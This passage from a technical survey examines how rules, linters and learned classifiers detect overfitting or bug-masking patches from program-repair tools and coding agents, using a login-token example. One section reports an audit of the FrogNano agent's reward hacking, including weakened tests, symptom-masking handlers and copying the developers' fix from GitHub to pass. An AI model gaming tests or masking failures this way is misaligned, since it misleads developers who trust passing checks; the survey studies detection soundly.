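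Banning one kind of edit thus pushes the search toward masking edits that the rules still allow. Rule 6 forbids the early return, but a tool that can write arbitrary conditions can mask the bug in many other ways. Liu found an example in SPR's patches for the FreeBASIC compiler. SPR had added the condition `dst->len == 7` because that string happened to have length 7 in the failing test and never in the passing ones. Rule 7 doesn't reject this condition because it isn't trivial.

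### Later trials during the search

Liu's rule for this case rejects a patch that compares a variable with a number that appears nowhere in the patched file or its headers. Two of Liu's other rules resemble Tan and colleagues' rules 6 and 7. A fourth only affects ranking, moving a patch up the list if the variable the patch adds to a condition is already in that condition.

Liu tested the rules on nine bugs for which SPR can find a correct patch but finds wrong ones first. A developer who reads the patches in order has to read the wrong ones first, and one libtiff bug had 209 of them. Liu reports that the rules reduce this reading by 44.7% on average. This is the mean of the nine bugs' percentages, so a bug with 2 wrong patches counts as much as the one with 209. Across all nine bugs, the number of wrong patches ahead of the correct ones fell by 25%, from 399 to 300. The rules rejected 86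 of those 99 patches and moved the other 13 below the correct ones.

Liu's rules kept the correct patch for 19 of the 20 bugs that SPR can fix. The exception was a Python "bug" that was really a deliberate change. The developers had decided to stop accepting two-digit years, so the correct patch disables the code that handled them. Liu had read these same patches and kept only rules that spared the correct ones, so the result is less impressive than the same score on new bugs would be. Liu also left out other patterns common among overfitting patches because they might reject correct patches.

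Checking early doesn't always save time. SPR ran 1.34 times as fast on average with Liu's rules, but it took about twice as long on one PHP bug because it had to check every patch and few matched a rule.

Wu (2020), in *Anti-patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools*, tested whether the rules carry over to Java. Among 484 patches by LSRepair, which searches for replacement code a whole method at a time, about 65% deleted an if-statement and 20% deleted a loop. Wu then added rules 2, 6 and 7 to jGenProg2, a Java version of GenProg. On 14 bugs, the number of plausible patches fell from 67 to 29, and the average repair time fell by 22.6%.

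That is a bigger drop than SPR's on CoREBench, but it has the same weakness. Before the rules, 13 bugs had at least one plausible patch, and 10 still did afterwards. Much of the drop comes from one bug that went from 16 patches to none, while another went up from 5 to 6. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because jGenProg2 searches at random and Wu recorded only the first run that produced any patches. Only one bug had a correct patch. The rules kept it, though Wu acknowledges that they could reject a correct repair that deletes a control statement.

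### Rules applied after the search

In all of these trials, the tool could look for another patch after a rejection. A rule can also filter a finished list of patches, and then a rejection is final. If SPR had stopped at its guarded return for the PHP error and a filter had then rejected that patch, the developer would have had no patch instead of the correct fix. But a filter doesn't replace one wrong patch with another, and its results are easier to interpret because every rejection is either a detection or a false rejection.

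Ghanbari applied all seven rules in this way to the output of three Java tools on 395 bugs. One tool, PraPR, makes small changes to compiled code and returns every plausible patch it can find, ranked by how suspicious the changed line is. Removing wrong patches moves correct ones up the list. With the rules, PraPR ranked 27.8% more correct patches first, but it lost up to 9.3% of its correct patches. With a better initial ranking, the gain shrank to 8.3% and the loss was unchanged. The other two tools gained nothing, and SimFix lost three correct patches and CapGen lost one.

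The rules therefore helped most where the ranking was poor. Ghanbari attributes this to their coarseness, since many unrelated patches match the same rule, but still considers them among the most practical filters available in 2019. Except for the two rules that no program can fully decide, the rules require little more than text matching, whereas a method that compares program runs can take minutes per patch and tens of gigabytes of memory.

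Xiong and colleagues checked 139 Java patches against the seven rules by hand. The rules rejected 27 of the 110 overfitting patches (25%) and 1 of the 29 correct ones. In *Automated Patch Correctness Assessment* (2020), Wang, Wen and colleagues took the same approach to 902 patches.

Results like these depend partly on how researchers decide whether a patch matches a rule. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention*, matched the rules to PraPR's types of edit and rejected every patch made with a matching type. They found that PraPR's patches fell mainly under four of the seven rules.

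### Rules for patches without edit operations

These trials all used patches from before coding agents, and a language model's patch is harder to check. GenProg builds a patch from explicit edits, such as deleting a statement. A language model writes new code, so a filter has to infer the edits by comparing the old and new files. In a line-by-line comparison, patch C removes `if claims["exp"] < now:` and adds `if int(claims["exp"]) < now:`. A filter that treated the removed line as a deleted if-statement would reject this correct patch under rule 2. To avoid this, a filter has to match old statements to new ones first, which gets difficult when a model rewrites half a function.

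The rules also concentrate on edits that models now make less often. Rules 1 to 5 don't catch the Guard-and-Go patches that Ebrahimi and colleagues found, because those patches keep the old code. Rule 7 catches only trivial conditions, and the conditions in these patches usually single out the reported case. Only rule 6, read broadly, would catch some of them. It would reject missing-element bypasses that return early with a default, whether or not the default is correct.

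Rule 2 may favor the wrong patches. It rejects a patch for deleting a condition, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues' deletion-sensitive checks reject a patch that keeps a condition the developers removed. When the correct fix is to remove an if-statement, a model that followed rule 2 would have to leave the condition in place and work around it, which is the behavior Ebrahimi and colleagues were trying to measure.

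Repair agents built on language models can also check patches early. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes one that runs static checks on its patches at two points in its workflow. The checks come from ordinary code analysers and linters, not from a list of forbidden edits, and the agent uses their output as feedback. An agent can revise a patch that fails a check, much as SPR could continue searching after a rejection. It can also find a different wrong patch that the checks allow, as GenProg did without its delete operation.

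## Can static rules catch swallowed exceptions?

None of the seven anti-pattern rules covers exception handlers, so they all miss patch E. Linters, which look for suspicious code without running it, do have rules about exception handlers in Python, Java and JavaScript.

Static rules would be useful for catching swallowed exceptions because tests often miss error handling. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examines changes that coding agents proposed to real projects. Tests left 86.0% of the error-handling constructs uncovered in the Java changes and 81.0% in the Python changes.

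### What a rule has to inspect

In Python, a `try` block holds code that might fail, and an `except` clause specifies which exceptions to catch and what to do about them. `except TypeError` catches one kind of error, while `except Exception` catches almost all of them. A bare `except:` also catches the exception Python raises when a user interrupts the program.

The rule also has to check what the handler does. A handler that re-raises the exception does not hide it. One that logs the error leaves a record, but the calling code may still receive a normal return value and continue. A handler that does nothing, or only returns a value, leaves no record.

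A static rule for swallowed exceptions has to check whether the patch added the handler. An ordinary linter reads one version of a file, so it reports old handlers along with new ones. A filter that did this would reject correct patches because of handlers that were already there.

Broad exception handlers are common in AI-written code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) examined 302,579 AI-authored commits and found that they introduced 484,366 issues, of which 41,374 (8.5%) were broad exception handling. All the issues came from 27,677 commits, so at most 9.1% of the commits examined added a broad handler. The count doesn't show how many of those handlers hid a bug.

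### Linter rules and patch E

OpenStack's *B110* documents the rule for swallowed exceptions in Bandit, a security linter for Python. The rule flags handlers that contain only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing. In the source code that OpenStack published, the rule by default skips handlers that name any exception type other than `Exception`, so `except BaseException: pass` is not flagged even though it catches more than `except Exception`. Bandit also accepts a bare `except:` that runs `pass` and then sets a variable, which its own test examples, in Debian's *try_except_pass.py*, label "silly, but ok". The linter Ruff has a version of the same rule, and its documentation, Astral's *try-except-pass (S110)*, recommends logging the exception instead.

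Other rules check how much the handler catches. Ruff's *blind-except (BLE001)* flags catch-all handlers unless they re-raise the exception or log its traceback. Pylint's *broad-exception-caught / W0718* also flags `except Exception`. CodeQL's *Except block handles 'BaseException'* flags only handlers that catch `BaseException`, including bare `except:` clauses.

CodeQL's *Empty except* comes closest to catching E, because it flags empty handlers even when they catch only a specific exception. Its example is a program that tries to give up its administrator privileges, fails, ignores the `SecurityError` and keeps running with them.

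The table applies four of these rules, with their default settings, to patch E and to four variants of its handler.

| Handler | Bandit B110 | Ruff BLE001 | Pylint W0718 | CodeQL empty except |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `except TypeError: return True` (patch E) | – | – | – | – |
| `except TypeError: pass` | – | – | – | flags |
| `except Exception: return True` | – | flags | flags | – |
| `except Exception: pass` | flags | flags | flags | flags |
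| `except Exception:` log the trace, `return True` | – | – | flags | – |

All five versions accept an expired string token. The first two behave identically, since `is_valid` returns `True` after the `try` block anyway, but CodeQL flags only the second. None of the rules flags patch E, because it catches one specific exception and its handler isn't empty. Ruff's and Pylint's documentation both recommend replacing a broad handler with a narrow one, and a model that follows this advice can turn the third version into E without fixing the bug.

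### A rule that compares the two versions

A filter for patches has information that a linter lacks. It has the old file, the new file and the failing test, so it knows which exception the patch was supposed to deal with. The following rule uses all three:

```python
def swallows_failure(old, new, failure):
    for handler in handlers_added(old, new):
        if (handler.wraps_any(failure.traceback)
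                and handler.catches(failure.exception)
                and not always_raises(handler.body)):
            return True      # reject the patch
    return False
```

Here `failure` comes from running the failing test on the unpatched program. Its traceback lists the line that crashed and the calls that led there. The rule rejects a patch that adds a handler around any of those lines if the handler catches the exception that the test raised and can finish without raising one. The rule checks the whole traceback because a patch could put the handler in the function that calls `is_valid` instead of `is_valid` itself.

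Patch E adds a handler that wraps the comparison that crashed, catches `TypeError` and returns `True`, so the rule rejects the patch. Because E indents the comparison, the rule must first match old statements to new ones, as the anti-pattern rules do. The rule accepts the two correct patches, C and K, because neither adds a handler. It accepts the masking patches D, R and G for the same reason, so it detects one of the four masking patches (25%).

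It also rejects legitimate handlers. One is the code that Pylint gives as the correct way to load an optional module:

```python
try:
    import platform_specific_module
except ImportError:
    platform_specific_module = None
```

This handler is the right fix if the program crashes on machines that don't have this module and the developers want it to run there without the module's features. The rule still rejects the patch because the handler wraps the line that crashed, catches the reported exception and carries on. OpenSSF's guide to secure Python code lists another legitimate case, in which a program ignores an exception while closing a file or network connection and the failure can't affect what the program does next.

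The login-token bug also has a correct fix that the rule would reject:

```python
# H: convert in the handler
try:
    if claims["exp"] < now:
        return False
except TypeError:
    return int(claims["exp"]) >= now
return True
```

H gives the right answer on all three tests from the first section. We could accept it by loosening the rule to reject only handlers that return a fixed value, as E does. But a model could then write `return bool(claims)`, which looks like a calculation but is always `True` here, because a token with an "exp" field is never empty. The looser rule would still reject the Pylint example, since `None` is a fixed value.

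### AIRA's checks on whole files

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) proposes a broader set of checks for code that fails silently. Parris suspects that models learn to write such code because people rate a program that crashes lower than one that returns a wrong answer. Of the 15 checks, 13 are automated for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The other two always return "unknown" and require a person to look at the code.

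Two checks directly address swallowed exceptions. C03 looks for broad handlers that suppress an exception, and C01 looks for code that reports success after an important operation has failed. Parris's example of C01 is a function that tries to save data, catches any exception, logs a warning and returns a status of "ok". Other checks cover related problems, such as a program that catches an error during startup and continues (C10), or a `None` that could mean either "nothing found" or "the search failed" (C06).

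C01 describes what is wrong with E better than any linter rule does, but applying it requires knowing that `True` means success in E. In a function called `is_expired`, returning `True` would cause a doubtful token to be rejected.

Parris first ran the scanner on the six company systems that had inspired its checks. It produced 4,120 findings, 1,239 of them from C03, in 1,643 files. Because of how these systems were chosen, and because there were no human-written files for comparison, the result shows little more than that the checks fire. Two later studies compared files from coding agents' contributions with human-written files.

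| Comparison | Files per side | High-severity findings per AI file | Per human file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, all languages | 300 | 0.267 | 0.203 |
| Pilot, Python only | 100 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Stricter matching, all languages | 955 | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| Stricter matching, Python only | 311 | 0.293 | 0.129 |

The second study matched files by language and size and allowed at most four files per project. Its overall ratio is 1.80, and the AI files had more high-severity findings in all three languages. C03 has the largest gap of the checks Parris reports, with 263 failures in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. Human files failed the check on unsupervised background tasks more often, so the scanner doesn't score AI code worse on every check.

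The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. The rate for AI-written Python nearly tripled between the two studies, although both drew their AI files from the same dataset, AIDev. The matching also did not control for what the programs do. A web server needs more error handling than a maths library, so a difference in the mix of projects could produce part of the gap.

The bigger problem for filtering patches is that Parris did not measure how many findings were real defects. Parris acknowledges that some flagged handlers are intentional and that the scanner can't tell who wrote them. The 185 C03 failures in human files suggest that a filter based on this check would often flag code that developers had accepted. AIRA also scans whole files, so it would need the old version of each file to check a patch.

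The missing error rate also weakens a comparison with a language model. Parris asked MiniMax-M2 to apply the same checks to three files. The scanner had reported 7 failed checks in one file and 8 in another, but the model marked all of them as passed. Parris takes this as a sign that models overlook hidden failures when they review code as well as when they write it. That may be right, but the scanner could also have flagged harmless code, and we can't tell which was wrong without a person reviewing the files.

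### FrogNano's audit of agent patches

In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) audited patches rather than whole files. FrogNano is a small coding agent from Microsoft Research, trained with rewards for patches that pass tests. The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned *reward hacking*, which includes raising its score without solving the problem. They checked its attempts at the SWE-bench Verified tasks against a list of 17 behaviours, two of which describe masking edits.

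The first, RH15, is a broad exception handler that suppresses the reported failure without fixing its cause. The criteria exclude narrow handlers that suit the cause, especially if the reference fix uses the same one. The second, RH14, is a branch that checks for a particular number or value to identify the reported example, then bypasses the faulty code. In Kim and colleagues' example, a patch switches to another method for matrices with five or more rows, the size at which the reported example starts to fail. SPR's `dst->len == 7` check works the same way. A branch for one database is acceptable if the bug occurs only in that database.

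The audit first uses rules to search the agent's commands and edits for anything suspicious, and an LLM judge then decides whether each flagged attempt is a hack. The judge receives the submitted patch and the reference fix, and its instructions state that most flags are false alarms and that it should answer "unclear" when in doubt. For RH14 and RH15, it has to decide whether the patch repairs the defect or only the symptom in the reported example.

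The rules flagged 546 of 2,499 attempts, and the judge confirmed 31 of those (5.7%) as hacks. A low rate is expected because Kim and colleagues designed the rules to over-report, but it shows how many correct patches would be lost if the rules alone could reject them. The judge checked only the flagged attempts, so the count excludes any hacks among the other 1,953.

Three language models agreed on 93.02% of the hack judgements. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.746. Both figures cover all kinds of hack, and Kim and colleagues give no separate rates for RH14 or RH15. The models can also agree on a wrong judgement. Most of the confirmed attempts weakened a test that the grading system later overwrote.

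The paper also states that the test setup blocked every hack. Its appendix contradicts this with a "confirmed effective" case, in which the agent downloaded the developers' fix for a Django bug from GitHub, submitted the same change and passed. The setup also doesn't protect against edits that mask bugs. Overwriting the test files undoes a weakened test, but it leaves a new exception handler in the program.

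Patch E would be a hard case for this audit. Its narrow handler counts against RH15, but the handler suppresses the error in the bug report, which counts in favour of RH15. A judge might well detect the problem by comparing E with patch C, a trusted fix, but a tool repairing a new bug has no such fix to compare against.

### When the syntax is the same

Changing one word in E can make it correct. Imagine that the developers decide that a string is never a valid expiry time, and that `is_valid` should refuse any such token. The right handler is then this one:

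```python
except TypeError:
    return False
```

E's handler and this one differ only in the value they return, as did the two guarded returns that rule 6 couldn't distinguish. A parser can show that the patch added a handler around the line that crashed, but not which value the developers want it to return.

A rule that always preferred the more restrictive answer would still miss some swallowed exceptions. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) gives `except Exception: return "deny"` as an example of a silent failure, even though it refuses access. The calling code can't tell whether the user lacks permission or the permission system has failed.

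*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found the same limit in security rules for agent software. Its clearest example is a list of forbidden items with one entry missing. The list looks exactly like a correct one, so the gap can be found only by checking the list against a specification of what it should contain.

An error can be swallowed even when the exception handler is correct. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a monitoring system whose checks could end in "fail" or, if the check itself crashed, "error". The summary counted only the failures, so it reported that everything was in order while some of the checks were broken. The mistake was a comparison with "fail" in a different function from the handler, so a rule that examines only handlers would miss it.

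A warning from a rule can still help someone write a better test. If the rule flags E, they can examine the case where the expiry comparison raises a `TypeError` and add the missing test with an expired string token.

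## How do patch-correctness classifiers work?

Tan and colleagues wrote their anti-pattern rules by reading bad patches and noting what they had in common. A patch-correctness classifier automates that step. The model learns from patches already labelled correct or overfitting, then predicts the label of a new patch. Most designs date from 2019 to 2023, and their developers tested them on Java patches, mainly from older repair tools.

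To build a classifier, researchers collect patches with known labels. They describe each patch as a list of numbers called features. A feature can be as simple as 1 if the patch adds a return statement and 0 if it doesn't. A learning algorithm then fits a formula that turns the features into a score, usually the estimated probability that the patch is overfitting. The classifier rejects every patch that scores above a chosen threshold.

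A threshold that catches more incorrect patches can also reject more correct ones. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) show this in *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness*, using the 139 Java patches that Xiong and colleagues had checked against the anti-pattern rules. Their score is reversed, so a high value means a patch is probably correct. With the threshold at 0.219, the classifier rejected 43 of the 109 patches they counted as incorrect and none of the 30 correct ones. But they found that threshold using the labels of the same 139 patches, and a developer has no such label for a new patch.

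### What ODS records about a patch

ODS is the easiest classifier to inspect because people chose its features by hand. Ye, Gu and colleagues built it for Java and described it in *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (2019). It works on syntax trees, which represent a program as nested parts. For example, an if-statement is a node with its condition and body underneath. ODS compares the trees of the buggy and patched files and lists the insertions, deletions, updates and moves that turn the first into the second. It can therefore record patch C as an update to one condition, whereas a line-by-line comparison would show a deleted if-statement.

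ODS turns this list into 202 features. Fifty of them describe the changed statements, including their operators, their variables and the kind of edit. Another 50 describe up to three statements before the change, and 50 more describe up to three after it. A further 26 record repair patterns that researchers had catalogued in developers' fixes, and the last 26 describe the setting, such as the type of the enclosing statement. Several features correspond closely to masking edits:

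| Edit | ODS features |
|---|---|
| Removes a condition or the block under it | `removePartialIf`, `removeWholeBlock`, `condBlockRem` |
| Adds a conditional block containing a return | `condBlockRetAdd` |
| Puts existing code inside a new if | `wrapsIf` |
| Puts existing code inside a new try block | `wrapsTryCatch` |
| Adds a null check | `missNullCheckP`, `missNullCheckN` |
| Adds a clause to an existing condition | `expLogicExpand` |

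None of these records the value that a new return statement gives back, which is what makes patch E wrong.

### How Ye and colleagues trained it

Ye and colleagues started from 62,824 patches by 11 repair tools. They discarded duplicates and patches that failed the developers' tests, which left 15,857 plausible ones. They then generated extra tests from the reference fixes and labeled the 8,299 patches that failed any of these tests as overfitting.

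The other 7,558 passed, but a generated test can easily miss a fault, so Ye and colleagues did not treat these patches as correct. They used 2,003 fixes written by developers as correct examples instead, which brought the total to 10,302 labelled patches. They then created synthetic correct examples to balance the two groups and trained the model by gradient boosting. This method builds a series of small decision trees, each a short sequence of checks on the features, and adds up their results.

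A model could score well on the set by learning to recognise who wrote a patch, because people wrote all the correct patches and tools generated all the overfitting ones. The set also leaves out any overfitting patch that the generated tests didn't expose, and subtle masking patches are probably more common among those than among the 8,299 they caught.

### What 71.9% means

To test ODS on unfamiliar code, Ye and colleagues trained the model once for each of 26 projects, leaving out that project's patches. It classified 71.9% of the 10,024 patches correctly.

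| | Patches | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 8,299 | 5,808 (70.0%) | 2,491 |
| Correct | 1,725 | 327 (19.0%) | 1,398 |

The 71.9% accuracy is hard to interpret by itself. Since 82.8% of the patches in the data were overfitting, a useless program that rejected every patch would have scored higher. The two rates in the table are more informative. ODS detected seven in ten overfitting patches and wrongly rejected about one in five correct ones.

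On Xiong and colleagues' 139 patches, ODS rejected 70 of the 110 overfitting patches and 5 of the 29 correct ones, while the anti-pattern rules rejected 27 and 1. ODS was again trained without patches from the project it was classifying. Feature extraction and training took about ten hours, after which ODS needed about 13 seconds per patch.

Among the features that the trees used most often, five suggested a correct patch: moving existing code, changing a single line, replacing one method call with another, modifying a logical expression, and resembling code already in the program. Five others suggested overfitting: using variables that belong to the whole class, changing a constant, adding a control statement, removing a whole if-block, and having a method call shortly after the change. Removing an if-block therefore counts against a patch in ODS, much as it does under rule 2, but other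 features can outweigh it.

Used alone, the 26 features describing the setting of a patch's change predicted the label with 89.3% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for the 26 describing repair patterns. All 202 features together reached 93.7%, which is higher than the earlier 71.9% because the training data included other patches from the same projects. Knowing where a patch made its change is useful if repair tools tend to edit the wrong places, but it has little to do with whether an edit hides a fault.

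Two examples that Ye and colleagues examined show that ODS can judge a patch by indirect signs. In a charting library, a check threw an exception if a range ended before it started. Nopol put the check inside a new condition, so that it ran only if two quantities were equal. ODS correctly rejected this patch, but it did so because the new condition used class-wide variables although local ones were available, not because the patch disabled the check. In a mathematics library, the right fix changed `solve(min, max)` to `solve(f, min, max)`. Two tools found exactly this fix, but ODS rejected it because no feature records a switch to a version of the same method with different arguments.

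### Scoring the login-token patches

ODS analyzes only Java code, so the much smaller model below illustrates how the same approach would treat the patches to `is_valid`. It has four features with invented weights. The model adds the weights of the features that a patch has and converts the sum *s* into a probability that the patch overfits, using the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

| Feature | Invented weight |
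|---|---|
| Removes a whole if-statement | +2.0 |
| Adds a return statement | +1.0 |
| Puts existing code in a try block | +0.5 |
| Changes only an expression | −1.5 |

| Patch | Features it has | Sum | Probability of overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (masking) | Removes an if | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| R (masking) | Adds a return | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| E (masking) | Adds a return, adds a try block | 1.5 | 0.82 |
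| C (correct) | Changes only an expression | −1.5 | 0.18 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies all four patches correctly. At 0.75, it would wrongly accept R. It does better than the anti-pattern rules on E, which none of them covers, even though only a small weight in the model relates to exceptions.

The model's success depends on which patches it classifies. Patch H, the correct fix, converts the expiry time inside the exception handler, but it also adds a return and a try block, so it gets the same 0.82 as E and the model rejects it. More features would separate the two, since H contains a conversion and a comparison that E lacks. But the model would learn to accept H only if those features went with correct patches in the training data, and in another project they might not.

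The opposite error is easy to produce as well. Patch L does the same thing as the masking patch G, but on one line:

```python
# L: guard inside the condition
if isinstance(claims["exp"], int) and claims["exp"] < now:
    return False
return True
```

A string token makes the first half of the condition false, so L skips the expiry check and accepts the token. Because L changes only an expression, it gets 0.18, the same as C, and the model accepts it. ODS could distinguish L from C because it records added clauses and new method calls separately. That would help only if added clauses were usually wrong, but developers often add clauses to conditions.

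### The same condition, right and wrong

With small added conditions, even a perfect description of the code may not be enough. Suppose that `is_valid` crashes on tokens with no "exp" field, and a patch changes the comparison to this:

```python
if "exp" in claims and claims["exp"] < now:
    return False
return True
```

Suppose a function that checks tokens crashes when a token has no expiry time, and a patch makes it accept such tokens. The patch is correct if the project treats these tokens as never expiring, but it is a masking patch if the project requires every token to have an expiry time, because the function should then refuse them. If the failing test checks only that the function doesn't crash, the patch passes in either project. Since the buggy and patched code are the same in both, a classifier that uses only the code must give the patch the same score in each project, and will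 be wrong in one of them.

The missing information is what the developers want the program to do. It might be in a bug report, in the documentation or in how other parts of the project treat such tokens. Later designs differ mostly in how they represent the code, and only a few add this kind of information.

### Learning the features

Choosing 202 features by hand takes expertise, and the `solve` example shows that people leave some out. Tian and colleagues instead produced the features with BERT, an early language model that turns text into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Similar texts get similar embeddings. Their version of BERT was trained on Wikipedia, with no special training on code. They embedded the buggy and patched fragments separately, then combined the two embeddings by subtracting them, multiplying them and measuring how close they were.

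Their first experiment assumed, as is common, that correct fixes are small, so it judged patches only by how close the patched code's embedding was to the buggy code's and rejected those that were too far away. With BERT, this caught 48,846 of 61,932 incorrect patches but kept only 57 of 893 correct ones. Lin, Wang and colleagues later found, in *Context-Aware Code Change Embedding for Better Patch Correctness Assessment*, that the dataset repeated one correct patch more than 700 times, so the low number of correct patches kept mostly reflects how the method treated that one patch, not correct patches in general.

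Training a classifier on the embeddings worked better. The best version correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 patches, 468 of which were correct. Given a random correct patch and a random incorrect one, it would rank the correct one higher about 81% of the time.

Lin and colleagues argued that embeddings of the changed lines leave out too much context. For example, one correct fix replaces `thisBuf.length - strLen` with `size - strLen + 1`. Judging it requires information about `size`, which an earlier line in the method compares with `strLen`. A classifier using BERT embeddings had misjudged this fix. Lin and colleagues' classifier, Cache, uses separate syntax trees for the buggy code, the patched code and the rest of the method. It splits each tree into paths between tokens, embeds the paths, and learns which to weight most heavily.

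*CCRep* (2023), which proposes another way to represent code changes, lists Cache's accuracy as 75.4% on a set of 1,183 patches and 98.6% on a set of nearly 50,000. In the larger set, which *CCRep* describes as partly synthetic, almost all the correct patches are one-statement fixes by developers, and all the overfitting ones come from repair tools. A model could therefore do very well on this set by separating short human fixes from machine-made edits, without learning anything about correctness.

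In Tian and colleagues' design, BERT produces fixed embeddings and only the classifier learns. *APPT* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) also fine-tunes BERT, adjusting it at the same time as the classifier, so that the embeddings come to reflect differences that matter for this task. On the same 1,183 patches, APPT reached 79.7% accuracy and detected 83.2% of the overfitting patches, which together imply that it rejected about a quarter of the correct ones. It also scored above 99% on the large set.

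### ComPass and contrastive learning

A newer classifier, from 2026, tries to make the embeddings less sensitive to style. Renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does, but it can change a model's verdict. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *ComPass*, wrote variants of existing Java code with 18 rules that preserve its behaviour, such as renaming a local variable, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or swapping the branches of an if-else. They then trained BERT to give a snippet and its variant similar embeddings and to give different snippets different ones. This is *contrastive learning*, and the quantity that training minimises is:

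```text
loss = -log( e^p / (e^p + e^n1 + e^n2 + ...) )
```

Here *p* is the similarity between a snippet and its own variant, and *n1*, *n2* and so on are its similarities to other snippets in the same batch. The loss is small when *p* is much larger than the *n* values. After this stage, the researchers fine-tuned BERT and a classifier on labelled patches, again adding rewritten variants.

ComPass correctly classified 88.35% of 2,274 patches. It detected 88.69% of the overfitting patches, and the published figures imply that it rejected about 12% of the correct ones. Accuracy fell to 84.72% without the contrastive stage. It also fell to about 81% on patches from a charting library that the researchers had kept out of the fine-tuning data.

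The 12% false-rejection rate may not hold for patches from repair tools, because 965 of the 1,169 correct patches came from developers and only 204 from tools. Someone filtering a tool's output needs the rate for those 204, which can't be calculated from the overall result without knowing how many of the roughly 140 wrongly rejected patches were among them.

Contrastive learning also seems poorly suited to detecting masking. It trains the model to treat two differently written versions of a method as the same, and two unrelated methods as different. E and its correct counterpart for a project that rejects string tokens are almost identical but return opposite results, and the contrastive stage doesn't deliberately include such pairs.

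Zhang and colleagues show a related failure by ComPass, which accepted an overfitting patch to a function that parses numbers. The patch adds a sensible-looking null check that can never take effect because an earlier line already handles null values. To reject the patch, a classifier would have to work out which inputs can still reach the new line.

### Adding tests, runs and bug reports

Other classifiers use more than the code. BATS (2022), for example, uses the failing test. *A Survey of Learning-based Automated Program Repair* (2023) classes it as unsupervised, meaning that it doesn't train on labelled patches. BATS looks for past bugs with similar failing tests and checks whether the new patch resembles their fixes. This is reasonable for common mistakes, but a failing test for a crash can resemble many others. If earlier developers fixed such crashes by skipping the operation that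 crashed, a masking patch that does the same will look correct.

*Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) runs the buggy program, the patched program and the reference fix on the existing tests and infers *likely invariants*, which are statements that held in those runs, such as "x is never negative". It treats an invariant shared by the buggy program and the reference fix as intended behaviour, and one that appears only in the buggy program as part of the fault. It rejects a patch that breaks an intended invariant or keeps one that is part of the fault.

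Their main example is a masking patch by Kali. A method in a mathematics library looped forever because it never checked whether its calculation had converged. Kali inserted `if (true) return;`, which ended the loop after one round and abandoned the calculation. The iteration counter increased by varying amounts in both the buggy program and the reference fix, but always by exactly one in Kali's version, which revealed that the patch was incorrect.

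If Invalidator finds no reason in the invariants to reject a patch, it uses a classifier that compares the patched code with the buggy code and the reference fix. On a dataset of 885 patches, the two stages together detected 79% of the overfitting patches, and 97% of the patches they rejected were overfitting. The invariants alone detected 51%, with the same precision.

The method needs a reference fix, and it would also struggle with patch E if the tests used only integer tokens and the unexpired string token from the bug report. E and C would then receive the same inputs and return the same answers in every run, so the invariants inferred from those inputs and answers would be the same. Only a run with an expired string token would distinguish the two patches.

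LLM4PatchCorrect gives its model the most information. *Automatic Patch Correctness Assessment with Large Language Model* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a way to judge patches from a new repair tool without first labelling any of that tool's output. It uses Starcoder-7B, an open language model for code, without further training. The prompt contains several labelled patches from other tools, similar to the one being judged, along with a description of the bug, the execution trace, the failing tests and the test coverage. It ends with the question of whether the patch is correct or wrong, and the score comes from the relative probabilities the model assigns to those two words.

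Zhou and colleagues held out each of 22 tools in turn and report an average accuracy of 84.4%. One patch that they use as an illustration puts two assignments under `if (false)`, which rule 7 would reject immediately. The illustration also shows how little a "bug description" can contain. Its text is only the message from a failed test, with the expected and actual values. That explains one input and leaves the intended behaviour on other inputs open. (Asking a more capable general model for a verdict, without retrieved examples, is a different method with its own evidence.)

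| Classifier | Input besides the changed code | Missing information about intent |
|---|---|---|
| ODS | Features of nearby statements and the setting | Bug report, tests, expected results |
| Tian and colleagues' embeddings | Unchanged lines shown with the patch | Bug report, tests, expected results |
| Cache | The rest of the method | Bug report, tests, code that calls the method |
| APPT | Unchanged lines shown with the patch | Bug report, tests, expected results |
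| ComPass | Surrounding code, up to a length limit | Bug report, tests, expected results |
| BATS | The failing test and fixes for similar past bugs | Expected results on inputs the test doesn't cover |
| Invalidator | Test runs and the reference fix | Behaviour on inputs the tests don't run |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | Bug description, failing tests, trace, coverage and labelled patches | Expected results that the description and tests leave out |

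### Accuracy by kind of edit

Separate accuracy figures for deletions, early returns and exception handlers would be the most useful result for masking patches. The ODS and ComPass evaluations report results by project and by component, and the ODS evaluation also reports them by repair tool, but neither reports them by kind of edit. The headline figures for the other classifiers also combine all kinds of edit. ODS has a feature for each of the three edits above, so the data for such a breakdown existed.

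ODS's results by tool can partly substitute for results by type of edit, because some tools, such as Kali, which only removes functionality, make only certain edits. Ye and colleagues trained a model on the other tools' patches, and it detected 70 of Kali's 82 overfitting patches (85%). It also rejected 4 of Kali's 6 correct patches, though six patches are too few for a reliable rate.

The results for conditions are less consistent. Nopol and DynaMoth both mainly repair conditions, but ODS detected only 17 of 30 overfitting patches from Nopol and all 21 from DynaMoth. It accepted the one correct patch from Nopol and rejected the one from DynaMoth. The comparison has no similar estimate for swallowed exceptions, so ODS's accuracy on patches like E is unknown.

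## Do rules and classifiers hold up on new patches?

Researchers usually test a patch checker on patches from a familiar group of repair tools, and the results depend on that choice. In *Automated Patch Correctness Assessment*, Wang, Wen and colleagues ran twelve checkers on 902 Java patches from 21 tools. Yang and colleagues later tested nine checkers, including six of the same ones, on 1,988 patches from one tool, PraPR. Most did worse on the PraPR patches, and several were no better than chance.

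### Two sets of patches

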